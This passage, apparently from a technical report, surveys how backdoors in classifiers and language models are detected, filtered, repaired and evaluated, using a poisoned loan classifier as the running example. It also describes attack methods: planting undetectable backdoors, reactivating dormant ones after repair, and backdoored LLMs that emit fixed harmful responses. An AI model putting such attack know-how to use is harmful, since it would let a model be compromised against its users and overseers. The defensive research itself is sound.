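The change consists of a pattern Δ and a mask *m*. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it with the pattern), so an image *x* becomes

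*A*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ

For a suspected target class *t*, the search looks for the *m* and Δ that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*A*(*x*))) + *λ* × |*m*|

over the clean images. The first term is the loss, which is high when the model's prediction *f*(*A*(*x*)) is not *t*. In the second, |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and *λ* sets how much a large change counts against the result. Wang and colleagues adjust *λ* during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up in class *t*.

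To decide what counts as abnormally small, they calculate an anomaly index for each class:

anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD stands for median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. One extreme value barely affects it. If the sizes follow a bell curve, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The method flags a class if its index is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median.

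Suppose the search on a ten-digit classifier gives these sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of change (pixels) | 90 | 84 | 102 | 96 | 78 | 110 | 88 | 22 | 94 | 100 |
| Distance from median | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 | 4 | 70 | 2 | 8 |
| Anomaly index | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The median size is 92 and the median absolute deviation is 8, so the index is each size's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 × 8 = 11.86. Only class 7 exceeds the threshold.

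In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method also flagged 23 people whom the attacker had not targeted. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours. Stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. When the method succeeds, the reconstructed trigger also helps the defender repair the model.

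### When the smallest change is misleading

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, looks the same each time and works on inputs from any class, and that most classes are not targets. If the trigger in the example needed 70 pixels instead of 22, the index for class 7 would be 22/11.86 = 1.9, and the method would miss it. In tests on traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could not detect patches larger than 14 × 14 pixels in 32 × 32 images. Detection also became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets.

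Detecting a trigger that works only on inputs from one class, such as one that makes a model label deer as horses but does not affect ships, requires a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues detected one such backdoor this way, but with ten classes the method needs 90 searches instead of ten.

Other triggers do not use a small patch. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that searches for a fixed pattern miss triggers such as a change in an image's style. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found that when the trigger slightly warped the image, the reconstructed changes were small for both clean and backdoored pairs of classes, so their size did not distinguish the backdoored pairs.

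The search may also find a natural feature, like the tennis ball in the experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, instead of a planted trigger. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an actual airplane. *Pick your Poison* also notes that the search can get stuck on a poor solution and miss even the simple patches it was designed to find.

### Learning from many clean and backdoored models

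Meta Neural Analysis detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. The defender trains many small models for the same task, some clean and some with a wide variety of backdoors, and gives them all the same test inputs. A separate meta-classifier learns to tell from the outputs which models have a backdoor. Training also adjusts the test inputs to make the clean and backdoored models easier to distinguish. The defender then runs these inputs through the suspect model and passes the outputs to the meta-classifier. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to image networks, feeding them patterns designed to reveal a backdoor.

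This approach doesn't depend on the trigger being small, but the unknown backdoor must affect the model's outputs in much the same way as the backdoors in the defender's collection. It doesn't compare classes with one another, so it can in principle work on a model with only two classes. However, a lender would need enough clean data to train the models in that collection, and with that much data it might prefer to train its own model.

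The largest test of detectors for finished models was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the organisers trained clean and backdoored models for each round. They released some for the teams to practise on and kept the rest on a closed server, where the teams' detectors had to score them.

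The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For each round, the table shows the best result from up to three teams using trigger inversion, the family of methods that includes Neural Cleanse.

| Task | Rounds | Best AUC per round |
|---|---|---|
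| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection in images | 2 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 5 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents trained to navigate a simple world | 2 | 1.00 |
| Malware in Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The weakest team scored only 0.61 in one of the image rounds, so the choice of detector matters a great deal.

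The Android round is probably the closest to business data because its models took lists of yes/no features as input instead of pictures. In another round, the models classified PDF files from 135 numerical features, such as the number of pages. Both rounds used clean-label attacks. A detector that measured how much each feature influenced the model's output reached an AUC of up to 0.99. These results are encouraging for tabular data, but the models were neural networks, and the detectors would need adapting to work on gradient-boosted trees.

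TrojAI's other main approach was to look for statistical anomalies in the weights, without running the model on any inputs. This was fast and worked best on small models, provided the team had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison. It was much less reliable on large networks. The organisers gradually released fewer practice models, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, because a real defender may have very few.

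The high scores may not carry over to a model that a lender buys. Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in a particular round. Many still worked when the network architecture changed but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass.

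Backdoors were also far more common in TrojAI than they are likely to be among models on sale. In two object-detection rounds, 290 of the 594 models had one. Suppose that 1% of models on sale have a backdoor, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the clean models. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag nine with a backdoor and 99 without. A lender would therefore have good reason to investigate a flagged model, but not to accuse the seller.

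### Language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in text than in images. A search can adjust a pixel's colour gradually, but it can't move gradually from one word to another, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. PICCOLO, a TrojAI detector for text classifiers, replaces each word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which the search can adjust gradually. It flags a model that reacts unusually strongly to one of the likely trigger words, so it doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Across 3,839 models, roughly half of them backdoored, its AUC was about 0.9.

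BAIT, a detector for models that generate text, looks for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence strongly links each word to the next. BAIT therefore tries possible first words after a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the prompt. On 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the response together. It also scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI.

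Reese and colleagues nevertheless describe large language models as an unsolved security problem. BAIT's tests used backdoors with a fixed response, such as a line of propaganda or a harmful command. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code could produce different text every time, so there would be no fixed sentence to find. TrojAI also didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, or models designed for advanced reasoning.

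### Checking inputs while the model is in use

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to stop inputs that contain the trigger. STRIP blends each incoming image separately with several clean images from different classes. If an ordinary picture of a dog is blended with a ship, then a truck, then a cat, the model should give varied answers. If the picture contains a strong trigger, the model may keep giving the target class.

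STRIP measures how varied the answers are by their entropy. For one blend, with *p*ᵢ as the probability the model gives to class *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

If the model divides its prediction equally among four classes, *H* is 2. If it gives 98% to one class and 2% to another, *H* is 0.14. STRIP averages *H* over all the blends and rejects the input if the average is below a threshold. The defender sets the threshold using clean inputs, for example so that only 1% of them are rejected.

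According to Reese and colleagues, STRIP assumes that the trigger overrides natural features. It is therefore unsuitable for a faint trigger that disappears when inputs are blended, or one that works only on inputs from a particular class.

Scale-Up multiplies all the pixel values by two, three and so on, up to the maximum brightness, and counts how often the model's answer stays the same. Ordinary images tend to change class as they become overexposed, while images with a trigger tend to stay in the target class. Scale-Up needs only the model's final answers, so it can check a model that runs on someone else's server. It assumes that the trigger still works after brightening and that ordinary images change class more often than triggered ones.

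Neither STRIP nor Scale-Up is easy to apply to a loan application. Two applicants' housing statuses can't be averaged, so a lender using STRIP might instead take each column at random from one applicant or the other. All three trigger columns would then survive in only one mixture out of eight. A genuine applicant with a good record, however, might be predicted to repay in almost every mixture, because most borrowers do repay. STRIP could therefore reject good applicants and let the attacker through. Scale-Up has no obvious equivalent for categories, because a value such as "home improvement" can't be multiplied.

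A filter can also learn from examples. One TrojAI team trained a network to compare a suspect image with reference images, using the internal activations of 288 traffic-sign models, half of them backdoored. Its decisions on whether to reject an image were correct 81% of the time with one reference image and 90% with 300. Unlike Scale-Up, it needs access to the model's internal activations.

Other defences try to clean every input without deciding which ones are suspicious. *BDFirewall* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes triggers in three stages, from the most visible to the least. The first stage cuts out conspicuous patches and fills in the gaps. The second separates faint overlays from the image, and the third adds light noise to disrupt almost invisible triggers and then restores the image. The method does not query the model. However, filling gaps depends on images being predictable.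 If a lender replaced an applicant's loan purpose with a more typical one, it would be assessing a different application.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No practical test of a finished model can detect some kinds of backdoor, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a dishonest contractor to train a loan classifier. The contractor could tell paying customers how to alter their applications slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, to guarantee approval.

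Their first result, which assumes that secure digital signatures exist, is that any classifier can be backdoored so that a defender who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. A defender who can inspect the model may still be able to detect the backdoor. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, note that the signature check remains explicit in the weights and is easy to find there.

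The second result covers defenders who have the weights and the training data. For Random Fourier Features, a simple learning method, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard, which roughly means that no efficient algorithm can detect a certain kind of hidden repeating pattern in noisy data. They prove a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint direction of extra variation that involves only a few columns.

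In both cases, the contractor uses the agreed data and training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Filters such as Spectral Signatures can't help because no record is poisoned. If the contractor supplies only computing power, the lender could provide the random numbers itself and require proof that the training followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take a lot of computation, and they are much harder to arrange when the contractor also decides how to train the model.

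Eggen and colleagues extended the approach to two modern image networks, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. In tests on 16 combinations of network, dataset and pair of classes, the attacks succeeded 85–100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse missed every backdoor. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect these backdoors. They also assume that the defender can't train clean models for comparison.

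These experiments are weaker evidence than the 16 misses suggest. Each backdoor redirected one class to one other class, which the standard version of Neural Cleanse was not designed to detect. In five combinations, the same altered images also fooled the unmodified model at least 80% of the time, so the backdoor added fairly little. In one case, accuracy on clean images fell by nine percentage points, which a customer might well notice. Another 2026 construction, by Choudhary and colleagues, does come with a proof, but Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights contain added noise, not with one straight from training.

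An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because spectral filters worked so well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related result for attackers whose secret rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned records. The training process has to learn the rule from those labelled examples, so a defender with as many examples of the same kind can learn it by running the same process. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it.

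Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the backdoored models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85–93%. When the rule was designed to be hard to learn, neither the models nor the reconstructions did better than guessing.

The result concerns reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it assumes the defender has labelled examples with and without the trigger. Kaneko also tried obtaining the examples with PICCOLO. The defender then needed roughly three times as many examples as with correct labels when the trigger combined three to eight phrases. With ten phrases, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Like SAGE, this approach is therefore most useful to a lender that has already identified some of the attacker's records.

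## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

A lender that distrusts its contractor's network can discard it or try to repair it. Wu and colleagues list both options for a defender who has only the finished model and perhaps a small set of trusted data. Repair means changing the model until the trigger stops working, without losing much accuracy on ordinary inputs. Song, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* that training a new model may be impractical because the original data is out of reach, the computation is too expensive, or the deployed model is hard to replace.

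### Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning

The simplest repair is to fine-tune the network on the trusted records in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why this often fails. A network is made of neurons, units that each output one number, called an activation. In the backdoored networks they studied, some neurons were inactive on ordinary inputs and responded only to the trigger. Training adjusts a neuron's weights only if at least one input activates it, so if no trusted record does, fine-tuning leaves those neurons as the attacker made them.

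Fine-Pruning therefore removes quiet neurons first:

1. Run the *n* trusted records through the network and compute the average activation of each neuron *j* in a late layer, *ā*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ).
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on the trusted records falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on the trusted records.

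Suppose five neurons, A to E, have average activations of 0.9, 0.02, 0.6, 0 and 0.4 on the lender's trusted loans. The lender removes D, then B, and accuracy doesn't change. When it removes E, accuracy drops, so the lender stops pruning. If B was the neuron that responded to the trigger, the backdoor is gone, although the lender never learns which neuron was responsible.

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoors. Fine-tuning alone was enough for face recognition, where it cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0%. For spoken digits it cut the rate only from 77% to 44%, and for traffic signs from 99% to 92%. Fine-Pruning brought these two down to 2% and 29%. (The traffic-sign attack counted any wrong answer as a success, which makes it harder to stop.)

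An adaptive attacker can make the backdoor rely on the same neurons as ordinary inputs. Pruning alone failed against this attack because removing the backdoor also destroyed the model's accuracy. Fine-tuning can still change those neurons because ordinary inputs activate them, and pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and digits and 37% for traffic signs.

Later tests were less favourable. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested a smaller image network and found that six attacks still succeeded 67% of the time on average after Fine-Pruning, compared with 37% after plain fine-tuning. They suspect that the network's last convolutional layer had too few neurons to keep the backdoor separate from the genuine task. A network for a loan table is likely to be small too. Eggen and colleagues wrote a backdoor directly into a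 model's weights and found that Fine-Pruning could not remove it without making the model unusable.

More aggressive fine-tuning removes more of the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned a network on 500 trusted images from CIFAR-10. When they doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the success rate of a blended trigger fell from 47% to 10%. Accuracy was 95% before fine-tuning, 92% after fine-tuning at the lower rate, and 89% at the higher rate.

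### Disturbing neurons to find the guilty ones

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than neurons with low activation. They scaled each neuron's weights up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Under the same limit, backdoored networks made more mistakes than clean ones. Most of those mistakes assigned images to the target class, even though no image contained the trigger. The weight changes had apparently activated the backdoor neurons.

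ANP gives each neuron a mask value *m* between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep) and looks for the masks that minimise

*α* × *L*(*m*) + (1 − *α*) × max *L*(*m* + *δ*)

Here *L*(*m*) is the average loss on the trusted data when the masks multiply the neurons' weights. The maximum is over all disturbances *δ* of at most *ε* per neuron, and *α* balances accuracy against robustness. The full version also disturbs each neuron's constant term. ANP then removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2 and does no fine-tuning.

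The method needs little data because it has few values to set. The network in the tests had 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons. With 500 trusted images, ANP cut the success rate of five of the six attacks to below 1% and that of the other to 4%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on average. The limit *ε* has to be set with some care. When it was large, searching harder for the worst disturbance made the repair less effective. The blended trigger's success rate rose from 0.5% to 31% because too many neurons unrelated to the backdoor began to appear linked to it.

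### Learning from a fine-tuned teacher

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network and uses it as a teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same trusted data to give correct labels and to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. For each group of layers, an attention map *A* adds up the squared activations at every position in the image. The training objective is

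(loss on the labels) + *β* × Σ ‖*A*(teacher)/‖*A*(teacher)‖ − *A*(student)/‖*A*(student)‖‖

where the sum runs over the groups of layers and the double bars measure a map's overall size. In a backdoored network, the maps concentrate on the trigger. Fine-tuning weakens this focus in the teacher, and matching the maps weakens it further in the student.

With 5% of the training data as trusted data, NAD reduced the average success rate of the six attacks from 99% to 7%, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. But Li and colleagues chose a different *β* for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do. A loan application also has no positions to map, so a lender would have to match the internal representations directly, which Li and colleagues consider less effective.

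### Training against the worst-case trigger

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treat repair as a contest between a trigger and a model. Their method, I-BAU, looks for weights *θ* that solve

min over *θ* of max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *C* of (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*ᵢ + *δ*), *y*ᵢ)

In the inner step, the defender finds the single change *δ*, no larger than *C*, that most increases the loss when added to all *n* trusted records. In the outer step, the defender adjusts the model to give the correct labels *y*ᵢ despite this change, and then repeats both steps. Unlike ordinary training against adversarial examples, which uses a separate change for each input, this method uses the same *δ* for every record.

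Just alternating the two steps gave erratic results, because the search for *δ* never quite finds the worst change. I-BAU therefore also estimates how the worst change depends on the weights, and uses that estimate when updating them.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't need to identify the target class or assume that most classes are safe. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers for seven of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected none of them. I-BAU cut the attacks' average success rate from 98% to 13%, but accuracy also fell, from 86% to 77%. Against single triggers, I-BAU usually worked within seconds.

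In principle, this makes I-BAU suitable for a model with only two classes. But on a loan table, the worst *δ* might raise everybody's income, making defaulters look like good borrowers. Training the model to keep predicting "defaulted" for them would reduce the weight it gives to income. A small *C* would limit this harm, but writing the trigger into three yes/no columns can change a row by 1.73, so *C* cannot be much smaller than that.

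### Newer repairs

Song and colleagues describe three later methods that try to move the model farther from its backdoored state. D3 pushes the weights away from their starting point while limiting the loss of accuracy. PGBD penalises changes in the internal representations that lead towards the target class. UPGP unlearns the backdoor and restricts its updates so that they interfere less with the main task.

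D3 was compared with the five older repairs on three image datasets, with every method given the same 5% of the training data. When the trigger was a simple patch on CIFAR-10, all six methods, including plain fine-tuning, cut the attack's success rate to between 0.6% and 5%. When the trigger differed from image to image, neither fine-tuning nor NAD got the rate below 10% on any dataset. D3 kept it at about 2% or less in every test, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the model's accuracy by more than seven percentage points for two of the three attacks.

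These figures are probably better than a defender would achieve, because Song and colleagues kept the most accurate version of each method whose attack success rate was at most 10%. Only someone who has the trigger can measure that rate. Overall accuracy can also hide a large loss in a single class.

### How much trusted data, and from where

Zeng and colleagues repeated their repairs of one backdoored CIFAR-10 model with smaller and smaller amounts of trusted data. Each table entry gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on clean images. Before repair, these were 100% and 85%.

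| Method | 2,500 images | 500 images | 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, then unlearning | 7% / 78% | 26% / 78% | 100% / 84% |
| Fine-Pruning | 100% / 81% | 86% / 78% | 98% / 73% |
| NAD | 7% / 47% | 9% / 39% | 6% / 36% |
| I-BAU | 7% / 82% | 5% / 80% | 4% / 77% |

The low attack success rates for NAD mean little because the repaired model gets most images wrong. In NAD's original tests, which used the same share of trusted data but a different network, accuracy fell only slightly. NAD also depends on randomly altered copies of the images. On traffic signs, where flipping an image can change its meaning, Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy fell from about 98% to between 10% and 48%. In the original tests, reducing the trusted data from 5% to 1% raised the average attack success rate after NAD from 7% to 36%.

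For the lender, 1% of the table would be 300 loans, including about 30 defaults if staff choose the loans at random. Any repair would have to rely on those 30 to preserve the model's ability to identify defaulters. Song and colleagues cite research showing that the success of a repair can also vary substantially with the source of the clean data. If staff checked only recent loans from one branch, the repair might damage the model's predictions for other borrowers.

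### Backdoors that come back

A repaired model can ignore its backdoor trigger and still retain most of what it learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* by training repaired models for five more epochs on 1,000 images. Most of the images were clean. The number with the trigger was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for an attack that began with 2,500 poisoned images.

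The backdoor returned after every standard repair tested, including ANP and I-BAU. The attack's success rate recovered by an average of about 82 percentage points in models repaired with ANP and 85 in those repaired with FST, a newer fine-tuning method. The training that restored the backdoor did not create one in a model that had never had one, so the repaired models must have kept something of the original backdoor.

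Min and colleagues found one repair that did last, which was to fine-tune the model on correctly labelled images that carried the real trigger. In one typical setting, the attack's average success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the further training. The defender must know the trigger to do this. A lender that had traced the attack to tenants with 60-month home-improvement loans could add that combination to the records of known defaulters and keep the label "defaulted". Without that knowledge, the most useful trusted records would be those of genuine defaulters who happen to have the combination, because they contradict the attacker's rule.

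An attacker needs access to the model or its data to do the further training, and might well have it. If the lender updates a repaired model every month on new applications, a few more poisoned applications could revive the backdoor. Min and colleagues also built an attack that adds a faint, specially computed pattern to inputs that already carry the trigger, without changing the model. This attack raised the success rate by 66 percentage points on average. But computing the pattern requires a retrained copy of the repaired model, and patterns made for one repair succeeded only 32% of the time against others.

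Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, identified the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor and compared their activations in repaired, clean and backdoored models on inputs with the trigger. On a scale from 0 for a clean model to 1 for the backdoored one, many repaired models scored high even when the trigger hardly ever worked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is dormant in these models.

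They then searched for a small change to the trigger that would reactivate the backdoor. The table gives average success rates for seven attacks on CIFAR-10, where each repair used 5% trusted data. Like FST, FT-SAM and SAU are newer repairs based on fine-tuning.

| Model | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, attacker sees the weights | Adjusted trigger, attacker only sends queries |
|---|---|---|---|
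| Repaired with Neural Cleanse | 57% | 98% | 72% |
| Repaired with NAD | 29% | 97% | 54% |
| Repaired with I-BAU | 7% | 85% | 60% |
| Repaired with FT-SAM | 4% | 96% | 75% |
| Repaired with SAU | 2% | 91% | 43% |
| Repaired with FST | 2% | 96% | 55% |
| Never had a backdoor | – | 85% | 57% |

The last row weakens the conclusion considerably, because the same search fooled clean models almost as often. Much of its success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from ordinary adversarial examples rather than a dormant backdoor. With queries alone, the models repaired with SAU were harder to fool than clean ones. The evidence is better on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. When the attacker could see the weights, the search succeeded 71% of the time on repaired models and 40% on clean ones. With queries alone, the rates were 41% and 14%. The retraining experiment by Min and colleagues is still stronger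 evidence, because their clean models resisted the retraining.

### A repair meant to last

Min and colleagues traced the problem to how little the usual repairs change the model. They mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original in varying proportions. After most repairs, the backdoor again worked more than 20% of the time once the original made up more than half of the mixture. After the repair that used the real trigger, the backdoor did not return until the original made up more than 80%.

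Their own method, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to achieve the same distance without knowing the trigger. It first reconstructs an approximate trigger from the model. At each training step, it takes the current weights *W*, moves a short way back towards the backdoored weights *W*₀, and works out there how to correct the model's errors:

*W* ← *W* − *η* × (gradient of the loss at *W* + *ρ*(*W*₀ − *W*)/‖*W*₀ − *W*‖)

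The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, *η* is the learning rate, and *ρ* sets how far back to look. The backdoor is stronger at that point, so the correction is larger and pushes the model farther from it.

After the same further training, average attack success rates were 4–5% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 and 7% on Tiny ImageNet, where one attack reached 14%. PAM lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. If the reconstructed trigger is badly wrong, PAM will push the model away from the wrong thing. Another weakness is that the researchers used different values of *ρ* for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although they report that results change little once *ρ* is above 0.3.

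Zhu and colleagues suggest that future repairs should also reduce the activity of the backdoor neurons. A defender cannot optimise their measure directly, because calculating it requires the trigger and a clean model for comparison. They also tried adding random noise to every query. With the strongest noise, the adjusted triggers still worked 57–75% of the time, and accuracy fell to about 70% or less.

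### Repair or retrain?

Every repair starts from weights that the attacker may have chosen. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out initial weights from which fine-tuning would produce a model that still contains the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning might help, and with enough noise this is the same as training from scratch.

Training from scratch removes any backdoor lying dormant in the old weights, but the new model can learn the backdoor again from poisoned records that a filter missed. This happened with the patch attack in the tests of Anti-Backdoor Learning. SPECTRE's filtering was more thorough and almost completely stopped a one-pixel trigger. Training only on trusted data avoids this risk, but there is rarely enough of it. When Li and colleagues trained networks on 5% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61–65%, compared with 86% for the backdoored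 model.

A lender that has its own training table should usually filter out suspicious rows and retrain. The main argument for repairing a model in 2018 was speed, since fine-tuning took an hour at most while training a large image network took days. That difference hardly matters for a table of 30,000 loans. Gradient-boosted trees have no neurons to prune or layers to fine-tune, so these repairs don't apply to them.

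Repair makes sense when the lender can't get the training data, or when the model depends on a large pretrained network that the lender couldn't afford to train itself. Even then, replacing the network with one from a more trustworthy source may be safer. If the lender keeps a repaired model, it should vet the data for later updates at least as carefully as it would vet the data for a new model.

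## Measuring whether a defence worked

After a lender filters its training table or repairs a model, it needs to know whether the trigger still works and how much accuracy the model has lost on ordinary data. Researchers usually measure these with the attack success rate and clean accuracy. But they count successful attacks in different ways, and clean accuracy can stay almost the same while the model gets much worse at recognising one class.

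Researchers can measure the attack success rate because they plant the backdoor and know its trigger. A lender that suspects a real attack but doesn't know the trigger can rely on published tests, or plant its own backdoor in a copy of its table and check whether the defence removes it.

### Scores for a model

Suppose a researcher plants the loan backdoor in a model and tests the model on 1,000 applications that were not in its training data, 900 from borrowers who repaid and 100 from borrowers who defaulted. The model assesses each application twice, once as submitted and once with the trigger written into it.

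| Applications | Model's answer | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 repaid, no trigger | "repaid" | 855 | 865 |
| 100 defaulted, no trigger | "defaulted" | 60 | 45 |
| 900 repaid, with trigger | "repaid" | 900 | 870 |
| 100 defaulted, with trigger | "repaid" | 95 | 60 |

The basic formulas are

clean accuracy = (correct answers without the trigger) / (inputs without the trigger)

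attack success rate = (triggered inputs assigned to the target class) / (triggered inputs)

robust accuracy = (triggered inputs given their true label) / (triggered inputs)

Clean accuracy falls from (855 + 60)/1,000 = 91.5% to (865 + 45)/1,000 = 91.0%. If the researcher counts only the 100 defaulters among the triggered inputs, the attack success rate falls from 95% to 60%, and robust accuracy rises from 5% to 40%.

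With two classes, these last two rates always add up to 100%, as long as examples from the target class are left out. With more classes, they may add up to less, because a repaired model might label a truck with the trigger as a ship instead of a deer. This lowers the attack success rate, but the answer is still wrong. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the shortfall from 100% was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200.

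BackdoorBench is a public collection of 20 attacks and 32 defences with shared code, and its creators have published results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. To rank defences, they use a single score, the defence effectiveness rating (DER):

DER = (max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

For the loan model, the rating is (0.35 − 0.005 + 1)/2 = 0.67. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. According to *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which introduced the rating, a score of 1 means the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy.

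The rating gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. A repair that lowers attack success by 50 points and accuracy by 20 scores 0.65, the same as one that lowers attack success by 30 points without lowering accuracy. Few lenders would consider these equally good, so the rating can't replace the separate figures for attack success and accuracy.

Abad and colleagues also complain that papers name their measures inconsistently. Dey and Islam use "poison test accuracy" to mean the attack success rate, where lower is better, while Li and colleagues' BDFirewall paper uses "poisoned sample accuracy" to mean robust accuracy, where higher is better.

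### Scores for a filter

A filter that flags suspicious records or inputs needs two other measures:

true positive rate = (poisoned items flagged) / (all poisoned items)

false positive rate = (genuine items flagged) / (all genuine items)

If the lender puts a filter in front of its model, and the filter flags 900 of the 1,000 triggered applications and 50 of the 1,000 originals, the filter's true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

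The share of poisoned examples a defence finds means little without the share of genuine examples it wrongly flags, and vice versa. Guo and colleagues tested a training defence called ASD on images with a visible patch. When 5% of the images were poisoned, it found all of them but also flagged 47% of the genuine ones. When 0.3% were poisoned, it flagged 50% of the genuine images but found only 12% of the poisoned ones, about a quarter of what flagging half the images at random would have found.

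The AUC, which TrojAI used to score detectors of backdoored models, combines both rates in one number. For a filter, it is the probability that the filter ranks a random poisoned record as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Dey and Islam show that choosing a filter by its AUC can leave the lender with a less safe model. They compared their class-centre filter with Confident Learning, a method for finding mislabelled records, on the dog pictures that an attacker wanted classified as cats. Confident Learning had the higher AUC (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted 2,728 images and the researchers retrained the network, the attack succeeded 67% of the time after Confident Learning and 26% after the class-centre filter.

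The AUC measures the whole ranking, but a filter deletes only the top-ranked records. Confident Learning placed far fewer of the falsely labelled images among them.

Counting the genuine records lost also helps to compare two filters that both stop an attack. In the test with trucks and deer, SPECTRE was almost as effective as the class-centre filter, cutting the attack success rate to 1.0%. But to catch 90% of the false labels, SPECTRE had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-centre filter. Much of that difference arose because Dey and Islam had SPECTRE delete the same share of every class.

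### Which triggered inputs to count

The loan model's 60% attack success rate after the defence is measured only on the defaulters. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) defines the rate this way, leaving out inputs that already belong to the target class. Counting all 1,000 triggered applications would give a rate of 99.5% before the defence and 93.0% after it. The defence would look almost useless, mainly because the model correctly approves most of the 900 good borrowers. The mistake matters less with ten equal classes, where a perfect model would score 10%, compared with 90% on the loan data.

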